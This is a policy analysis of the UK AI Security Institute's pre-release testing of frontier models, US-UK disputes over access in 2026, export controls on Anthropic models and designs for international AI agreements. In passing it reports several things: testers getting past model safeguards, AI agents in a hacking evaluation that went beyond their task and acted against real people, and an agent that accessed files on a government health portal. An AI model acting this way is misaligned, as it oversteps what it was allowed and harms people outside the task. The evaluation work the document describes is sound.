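Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that by January 2026 the British institute had published detailed tests of only two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The article has some errors, including the year the institute was founded, so the count may not be exact. It also reports that the institute had tested 22 models it did not name, and that testers could get past the safeguards of every one. Anonymous results are useful for describing the industry but don't help someone choose a model.

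The two bodies published together again on 23 July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a given software vulnerability. Its graph shows 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide as the error bars in the 2024 reports, so a reader comparing the graphs could wrongly conclude the newer results were less precise.

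Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Testing such a model is closer to the plan in the 2024 memorandum. The exercise therefore shows that the two bodies could still publish together in 2026, but not that they could still do so for an unreleased American model.

The US centre and UK AISI also separately tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. UK AISI found that the models' hacking abilities were similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a new closed model may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

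The best-known British tests of 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a suite of 95 hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of those at the expert level and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The institute also built a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it required 32 steps, which would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The network had no active defenders, so these results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

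Limits on length also matter more in the newer tests. In 2024, cutting Claude's limit on Cybench from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point. In the simulated network, The Decoder reports, models kept improving as the token limit rose to 100 million. A test with a low token limit could have missed a large part of what they can do.

In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their assigned task in a hacking evaluation and acted against real people. It paused its most dangerous hacking tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and changes to the evaluations. UK AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Restricting it was clearly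 right after the incident, but may make the tests a little less realistic.

Later that month Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the announcement did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that the institute was working with the US government, after reports that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers.

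The two institutes now rarely publish together, and most testing seems to happen out of public view. Public records do not show how many of the same unreleased models both governments tested, whether they exchanged scores, or whether a developer ever delayed a release because of their findings. The institutes may be cooperating closely in private, or they may now work mostly alone.

### Is it worth having two testers?

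The strongest practical argument for working together is that each body can use what the other has built. The US centre ran its hacking and machine-learning tests on Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and used the British institute's attacks on Claude's safeguards. Sharing saves time when both have only a short period with a model. But it also passes on any mistakes in the shared work, so each body still needs some tests of its own.

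They also have access to different experts. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, helped write the British institute's private set of criminal requests. Specialists from two American agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, read o1's attempts at the hacking tasks and judged how realistic the tasks were. People who know how real attackers work can notice problems that a percentage score doesn't show, such as a task that looks hard but has little practical use.

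Some of that knowledge is classified, so outsiders cannot easily judge the benefit. The British biology results might be the most valuable part of the 2024 tests, or they might add little to the American results. Sharing classified information lets two governments check each other's work, but the public has to trust them both.

Having two teams test a model makes it more likely that someone finds a dangerous ability early, but it doesn't give either team more time. The UK institute wrote that time constraints kept it from estimating the upper limit of o1's abilities, and users with months to experiment may find abilities that the testers missed.

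Access is voluntary, so the developer also controls much of the test. It chooses which version to supply and for how long, and the early version of o1 shows how much that choice can affect a score. The arrangement can work well when a company wants help, as the generous access in 2025 shows, but a company with something to hide would be unlikely to offer the same access.

Neither institute can stop a release, whatever it finds. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes concluded that known attacks defeated the model's safeguards, but they did not claim the release was wrong. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The risk was also fairly low, because the model failed most hacking tasks above beginner level. The same weakness would be far more dangerous in a model that can carry out a 20-hour attack on a company network.

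## Who decides which government can test a model first

The British institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees to supply it. It has no legal power to compel a company, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In 2026, developers' willingness to supply models turned out to depend partly on the White House.

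The US centre has no power to demand models either, but its position is stronger than its voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI suggest. CAISI, as the centre was then called, described itself as the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and said experts from other agencies could join its evaluations. A developer that refused would therefore risk annoying a government that buys AI systems and controls exports, whereas the British government has much less to offer or withhold.

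### Thirty days for Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out how developers could give the US government early access to their models. The order tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose some of those partners.

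The order doesn't mention foreign testers. If the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", the United States tests first by design. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before the planned release. Both governments could test for all 40 days if they started at once, but if the US government takes its 30 days first, Britain gets ten. If the developer finishes only 30 days before the planned release, Britain gets no time unless the developer delays it.

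Joining the framework is legally voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies which stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

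Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and was meant for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Business Standard recalled this restriction in its September report on the dispute over British testing.

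The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to look for software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It added that the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without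 finding a general way around them. So the British institute was still testing Anthropic's unreleased models in the weeks before the order.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, its export-control office, privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published this letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

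More fundamentally, Anthropic may not have exported anything. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users get answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or source code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology was not a release.

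The government could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by training their own model on its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can, with much effort, recover a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay's argument seems stronger, though no court had settled the question when the essay was published.

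The US government may have no clear legal power to stop British staff from sending prompts to a model that stays on American computers. It would have a much stronger case if the developer sent the weights to London.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

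In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* adds that Anthropic offered the government more early access to models that could affect national security.

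Most foreign organisations still could not use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the model had clearance for US organisations and that it would "coordinate with the government" on adding international partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company was consulting Washington before giving foreign organisations its most capable hacking model, even without a formal export control. OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government, which had requested the limit but not ordered it.

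### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to a group of US organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that American testers received the model before release but the British institute did not, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the lack of access to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads Parliament's business and trade committee. De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The decision was therefore not aimed at Britain in particular and did not affect every developer.

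The dispute widened on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House and Anthropic did not at first respond to Bloomberg's questions, and OpenAI declined to comment.

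Officials from two governments gave matching accounts, so the request very probably happened. Its exact wording and starting date are unknown, as is whether Anthropic was already following it when it withheld Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the unnamed US official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had finished testing Astra first.

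The request may also have followed from the framework that Trump ordered in June. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but did not publish it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

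The White House then reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most restricted model, which the institute had been without since 1 September.

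Narayan's example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, is weak evidence that the dispute is over, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement doesn't show that the institute has received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

The minister was cautious about how long the new arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carried the interview, reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to bring ministers and technology executives together. Britain seems to have regained access through lobbying and personal contacts, and this administration or a later one could withdraw it again. On 17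 November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still thought the institute could not take its access for granted.

### American systems first, or both countries at once

The unnamed US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received the models. A model that is very good at finding security flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. If US agencies get it a month early, they can fix some of their own software before anyone can use the model to attack it.

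This is a good reason to delay a public release, but a weaker reason to keep the model from a British testing team, which works for a close ally and does not release the model to anyone. The remaining risks are that someone steals the model from the testers or that it does damage during a test. Better security could reduce both without a month's delay.

The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. British and American hospitals may well run the same software, so both countries can repair a flaw found in London. However, this is mainly an argument for sharing findings quickly, and Britain could get findings from the US centre without testing the model itself.

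A better argument for British access is that more testers find more problems. The British institute is much better funded than the US centre, and the two have found different faults in the same company's products. The Fable 5 case supports this argument only partly, because Amazon's researchers found a weakness that earlier testers had apparently missed, but those testers included both governments.

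Britain also has a diplomatic interest in keeping access. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the country to be an "honest broker" on global AI standards and to make them the main focus of its G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain would find that role much harder to play if its institute could test models only after everyone else had them.

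Refusing the White House would have done the companies serious harm. Anthropic had already lost its two best models for 19 days, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a disagreement over military use. Britain had no comparable way to punish a company for withholding a model. Anthropic's apparent compliance is therefore not evidence that it thought the British testers were unsafe or unhelpful.

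In June Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. After the controls ended, it asked for the same rules to apply to its competitors. This would suit Anthropic, because it was the only company that had received such an order. OpenAI was unhappy too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the limited GPT-5.6 release that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

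Nobody outside the process knows the rules, which is part of the problem. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that governments should review frontier models before release, but wants published thresholds and time limits. She cites export rules on encryption, under which the government published the key length above which controls applied but kept its assessment methods secret. The US government could take the same approach with allies by publishing the length of its own review and the day a trusted foreign tester may start, without revealing anything about its classified tests.

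### Whether the tester is safe

Developers that supply models without their usual safeguards need to trust the tester's security as well as its judgement. An accident at the British institute damaged that trust in August 2026, when AI agents in a hacking test acted against real people.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 while the institute was still pausing its most dangerous hacking tests, and the reported American reversal came ten days after the institute announced its new precautions. The timing may be a coincidence, since the US official's stated reasons concerned American systems and Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone abroad. But an American official who already wanted to keep new models in the US could have used the incident to argue for it.

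Calling the British institute unusually careless would be unfair. An OpenAI agent had gained access to files on an Australian government health portal in June. The British institute also reported its own accident and changed its methods. If governments respond to such reports by cutting off access, testers will have a strong reason not to report the next accident.

Executive Order 14409 lists the protections developers can expect when they give models to the US government, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and safeguards against dishonest insiders. The British institute could offer equivalent protections in each agreement and invite the US centre to inspect its testing environment. This would take far less effort than a new law or a diplomatic campaign, but it would not help if the White House simply wanted American agencies to go first.

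### Goodwill, contract and law

| Basis for access | Example | If the developer refuses | What could still block access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | The British institute's current arrangements | Ministers can lobby | A request from the White House |
| Contract | A binding promise to supply each new model (hypothetical) | The institute can sue | A US legal order, or the end of the contract |
| Law | The EU's AI Act | The Commission can fine the developer | A US legal order, or a decision not to sell in the EU |

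Voluntary cooperation has worked better than the table suggests. In 2025, OpenAI worked more closely with the British institute than it had to. A law requiring companies to hand over their models could hardly make their engineers helpful.

A binding contract with the British institute would have made some difference in September. Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly received a request, not a legal order, so they would have had to weigh it against their contractual duty, and they might have welcomed an excuse to decline. In June a contract would have been almost useless, because contracts commonly release a party from a promise it could keep only by breaking the law. Developers would also want something in return for signing, such as computing power or information about threats.

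The European Union relies on law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself. It may do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, or to assess compliance when a developer has not supplied enough information. The Commission can appoint independent experts, require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

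The Commission needs a reason to use this investigative power. It does not entitle the Commission to test every new model before release, which is what the British institute tries to do. The Act also applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it probably would not cover a model available only to US organisations, like Mythos 5.1 in September. If the US government repeated its June order while the Commission was demanding access, the developer could not obey both and would most likely take the model off the European market.

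Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the UK institute more independence from ministers. Two years later, the institute still cannot compel companies to submit their models for testing.

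Such a law could require developers to let the institute test a frontier model before selling it in Britain. Parliament could enforce it because it controls access to the British market. But a company might launch later in Britain or not at all, as Meta and Apple have done in Europe, and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's. The law also would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model in Britain.

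Parliament could instead require any developer that sells AI in Britain to give the institute a new model whenever it gives that model to another government. This would cover Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic sells other models in Britain. The rule would also conflict directly with the White House's wish to test models first. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The United States has already suspended a technology deal over unrelated trade complaints, so it could retaliate against such a rule in ways that seriously hurt Britain.

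Forcing developers to hand over models might also damage the cooperation the institute already has. A company may show a research body its unfinished safeguards but send a regulator only what its lawyers have approved. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the power to demand models to a separate regulator, which would use it only after a developer refused and would then ask the institute to run the test. The law would hardly affect developers that cooperated. This seems the most sensible version, although it still could not override an American export order.

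Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI testers and do more research on verification. Its testing software, Inspect, is already used in the United States, which gives the Americans a practical reason to keep working with the institute. The institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but these are still some months behind the best closed models. If it had to wait for an open-weight equivalent of a restricted model like Mythos 5.1, Britain could spend half a year defending itself against abilities that its experts had never tested.

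## From a two-country partnership to wider agreements

Britain's dispute with the White House was so damaging because Britain had no other source of unreleased American models. Britain has also belonged to a network of testing institutes since 2024, and in 2026 it signed agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway. These partners can share methods, staff and warnings, but they cannot replace the access American developers provide. Agreements to limit how developers use their computing power exist only as proposals.

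### The international network and its joint tests

The US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them, although it had signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit a year earlier. The members planned to cooperate on research, develop common ways of testing models, write shared guidance and help countries with less expertise take part.

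In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits, because their joint work has mainly been on how to measure models. The network doesn't regulate developers or give its members a right to see unreleased models.

Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in time for the San Francisco meeting. The test covered academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model adds facts that are not in the document it is summarising.

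In early 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise on safeguards in different languages. The participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts were in ten languages (Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu) and covered five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Another AI model marked the answers, and people reviewed them.

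The safeguards and the AI marker both worked better in some languages than in others. The marker's inconsistency matters more for comparing countries' results. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu. If the marker mistakes 2% of the English refusals and 10% of the Telugu refusals for compliance, the measured refusal rates will be 88% and 81%, a difference caused entirely by the marker's errors.

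Chance can produce a gap of the same size. If two institutes each send n different prompts to a model whose true refusal rate is p, the standard error of the difference between their results is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Dividing 6,000 prompts evenly among nine translated languages and five kinds of request leaves about 133 per combination. If the true rate is 90%, the difference between two results has a standard error of 3.7 points, so they could easily differ by up to seven points by chance. Narrowing that range to two points would take about 1,700 prompts per combination. Using translations of the same prompts reduces the noise somewhat, but a literal translation may change how harmful or natural a request sounds.

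An exercise in July 2025 moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, which was sensible because results could differ by eight points even when one institute repeated a test.

The published participant lists for the language and agent exercises include nine of the ten founding members but not the United States, which has most of the leading developers. The exercises were still of practical use to the others. Kenya, for example, now has good reason not to accept an American safety test conducted only in English, because it would not show how the model behaves in Kiswahili. Any scheme for sharing results would have to let countries add tests in their own languages.

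### Agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway

Britain's bilateral agreements of 2026 use much of the language of its 2024 memorandum with the United States, but each adds something.

| | United States, April 2024 | Australia, May 2026 | Canada, October 2026 | Norway, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All institute work, within law and contracts | Capabilities and research findings | Risks and capabilities, with secure channels for sensitive reports | Capabilities, risks and good practice |
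| Evaluation | At least one joint test | Shared good practice | Will explore coordinated evaluations | Shared good practice |
| Standards | Work with other countries on testing standards | International good practice for testing | Interoperable standards, and priorities for common ones | Cooperation in international standards work |
| Compute | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Hosting and new hardware |

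The Australian agreement adds the least. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announces a memorandum between the two countries' institutes, with a particular focus on AI-assisted cyberattacks and how the same systems could strengthen defences. The memorandum also allows for staff exchanges. Australia's institute is newer, so it benefits from British experience. Britain gains a partner with its own experts, but Australia has no leading AI developer to introduce to the British institute.

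Canada's agreement renews a partnership from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reports. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, so Britain and Canada already have secure ways to exchange secrets. Britain's 2024 memorandum with the US didn't specify any secure channels. Even with secure channels, contracts with developers may prevent the institutes from sharing some results.

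The same agreement aims for standards that "enable recognition" of good security practices, which could become a step towards mutual recognition of security checks. For now, the two countries have agreed only to work on the standards, which would provide for recognition of practices, not test results.

Norway's agreement is the only one of the three that covers compute. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers promise to explore secure commercial hosting of "national compute assets and public workloads" and the use of new AI chips from either country. Norway has plenty of clean electricity, which data centres need. The statement also covers defence AI and cooperation between the British institute and AI Norway, its Norwegian counterpart. It creates no legal obligations, and the cooperation depends on available funding.

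This cooperation concerns the supply of computing power, and the statement contains no duty to report large training runs. Hosting would still raise some of the same questions as compute governance. If a British public body ran its AI systems in a Norwegian data centre, the two countries would have to decide who could read the usage records and whose officials could enter the building. Settling these questions between friendly governments, for work that neither wants to hide, would be useful practice for harder cases.

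Britain has other partners too, and the AI Security Institute lists a June 2026 joint statement with Germany on developing advanced AI safely. Bilateral agreements are quick to make because each needs only two signatures, but they leave Britain as the link between partners who may have no agreement with each other. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to connect every pair (10 × 9 ÷ 2), which is a good reason to use the network when they all need the same thing.

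### Five designs for a larger agreement

Friendly governments that share test methods have little need to punish cheating, but an agreement to restrict powerful AI would need a way to do so. Proposals for such an agreement are mostly modelled on arrangements in aviation, nuclear energy and trade.

| Design | Who joins | What someone checks | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions | States willing to regulate their developers to a common standard | Each state's laws, regulator and enforcement | Members restrict trade with it in AI products and chips |
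| International inspectorate | States with large data centres, above all the US and China | Chips, sites and training records | A report to a political body that can impose sanctions |
| Supplier club | States that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines | Whether buyers meet the club's conditions | It gets no new chips, parts or servicing |
| Mutual recognition | States with competent testers or auditors | One another's laboratories and methods | The others stop accepting its results |
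| Global compute regime | Ideally every state | Chips from factory to user, and the runs they perform | Chips refuse the run, or regulators seize them and fine the owner |

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme that would certify countries rather than companies. For compute, its standards might require a register of large clusters and advance notice of large training runs. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and would not export specialised inputs such as AI chips to it. A country that let its developers ignore the rules would lose customers and supplies.

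The proposal is partly modelled on civil aviation. A United Nations agency audits national aviation authorities, and governments can restrict airlines from countries with poor oversight. But officials can see which country a plane comes from when it lands, whereas they can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified AI model helped design it. The trade penalty would also be very hard to use against the United States, because its partners would lose access to most of the best models and chips. The proposal would work better for bringing smaller countries up to a standard that the largest ones had already accepted.

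An international inspectorate would send its own staff instead of relying on national regulators. It could use the random chip inspections and training records described earlier. The usual model is the IAEA, whose board can report a violator to the UN Security Council. The Council may then impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. If the inspectorate were built the same way, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each veto sanctions against themselves because both are permanent members.

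The nuclear comparison has another weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries accept inspections because they have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only to civilian sites that they choose to offer. For AI, the leading countries would have to accept the strictest inspections. A compute limit would also be less stable than a nuclear one. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and that figure hardly changes. The compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so members of an AI inspectorate would have to renegotiate the limit or delegate the decision. Even with a stable limit, a country may leave the agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

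A supplier club, like the chip club described earlier, would need only a few members, who would sell only to buyers that reported large training runs and allowed checks on them. The nuclear precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed after India tested a bomb in 1974. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition, largely because the United States wanted to sell it civilian nuclear technology. A chip club could come under similar pressure whenever an important ally or customer broke the rules.

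Losing access to new chips would hurt a violator, but slowly. If the largest training runs elsewhere kept doubling every six months, they would be 16 times as large after two years, while a country with a fixed stock of chips could do no more computing than before, a serious handicap in a race. However, if training efficiency tripled each year and the country could keep up with the new methods, after two years its old chips could produce a model that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. The violator would fall further behind its rivals but could still build more dangerous models each year.

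Mutual recognition requires less of governments than any of these designs. Chemical regulators have used it since 1981 under an OECD system, in which member countries accept safety studies done by approved methods in other member countries, and inspectors check the laboratories. Governments could likewise recognise each other's model evaluations and audits of training compute. A country that did careless work would lose recognition, and companies would have to repeat their tests elsewhere.

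A chemical sample behaves much the same in different countries, but in the network's exercises a model's apparent safety varied with the language and the grader. A developer can also change its model after the test. Recognition of a test result would therefore have to cover a particular version of the model, with particular tools and safeguards, and expire when any of these changed significantly. Audits of training-compute totals might be easier to standardise, because each total describes a run that has already happened, but governments would first have to agree on what to count.

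The "Compute Pause Button", the worldwide limit on training runs that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most ambitious of the five designs. It combines three kinds of control. The first kind is built into the chip, such as a cap on the number of operations, a licence that has to be renewed, or a limit on which other chips it can work with. The second traces chips and their users through registers, custody records and customer checks. The third limits how many advanced chips factories produce and where companies can sell them.

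They compare these controls to the legs of a tripod, which falls if one is missing. This is a serious problem because the controls inside the chip are not ready, and limits on production would need the consent of every major chipmaking country. Production quotas would also make chips scarcer for medical research, weather forecasting and other uses. The other four designs could start with a few countries and still be of some use, but a pause that left out either the United States or China would probably just move the race to whichever country was left out.

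Their reason for relying on compute is strong, however. Tests can only look for dangers that the testers have thought of, and a model may have others. A compute limit stops the model before anyone needs to know what it can do. Most recent diplomacy has instead centred on tests, with little or no mention of compute.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models during the UN General Assembly. It was signed by 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier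 AI models*, 2026).

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" by independent evaluators, although only a government can make a test mandatory. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crossed a "capability threshold".

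Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the Call is not binding and does not mention compute. It contains no thresholds, inspection powers or penalties. If governments want to meet before a dangerous model exists, they will need a signal that comes earlier than a capability test, most obviously the size of a planned training run.

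Britain seems to have declined to sign the Call more because of Washington than because of the text. The Armenian site mitk.am (2026) cites a person familiar with the British government's thinking, who said the government wanted more cooperation but feared that formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. In the same article, Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist involved in the UN's work on AI, worries that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could. The leaders of all three countries that signed bilateral agreements with Britain in 2026 signed the Call, so Britain is working closely with the Call's supporters while staying outside it.

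The UN's process is slower. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

### The Manchester Compact and the institute's letter

The day after the Call, Burnham told the General Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles that each country then put into practice. He wants the result to be a "Manchester Compact" on AI, due at the leaders' summit in his home region in November 2027.

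10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four "guardrails" he proposed to a parliamentary committee on 30 November:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public, through science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

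None of the four mentions compute, though the one on openness could easily cover a duty to report large training runs, and the one on independent checks could cover an audit of the reported figures. Britain has a reason to leave such details out at this stage, because much of the G20 can agree that people should control AI, but a reporting threshold would immediately raise the question of whose companies had to report.

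The G20 would also be an awkward place to negotiate rules on chips. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is not a member, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU or as a guest. But the group includes both the United States and China, so it is better suited to agreeing duties for developers.

The response to the 2008 financial crisis is an encouraging precedent for the method, but it was slow. G20 leaders endorsed tougher international rules on bank capital in 2010, and countries phased them in until 2019. Every large economy had its own banks, and most of those banks had just lost money, so each country had something to regulate and a reason to do it. By contrast, most of the leading AI developers are in only two G20 members. The other members would be asking those two to accept limits, with much less to offer in return.

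Burnham supported his case with *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, from the British institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. According to the extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI does this without people, had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months". They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The extracts do not mention compute.

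The letter carries weight because the institute has tested many of these models itself, but it is an expert judgement about the future that the directors called highly uncertain. Its timing was also political. Burnham asked for a letter setting out the institute's strongest concerns to coincide with his appearance before the committee, according to the Greek site enikos.gr, citing a Politico analysis. None of this makes the warning wrong. His team was still working on the four guardrails that weekend, which explains why they are so general.

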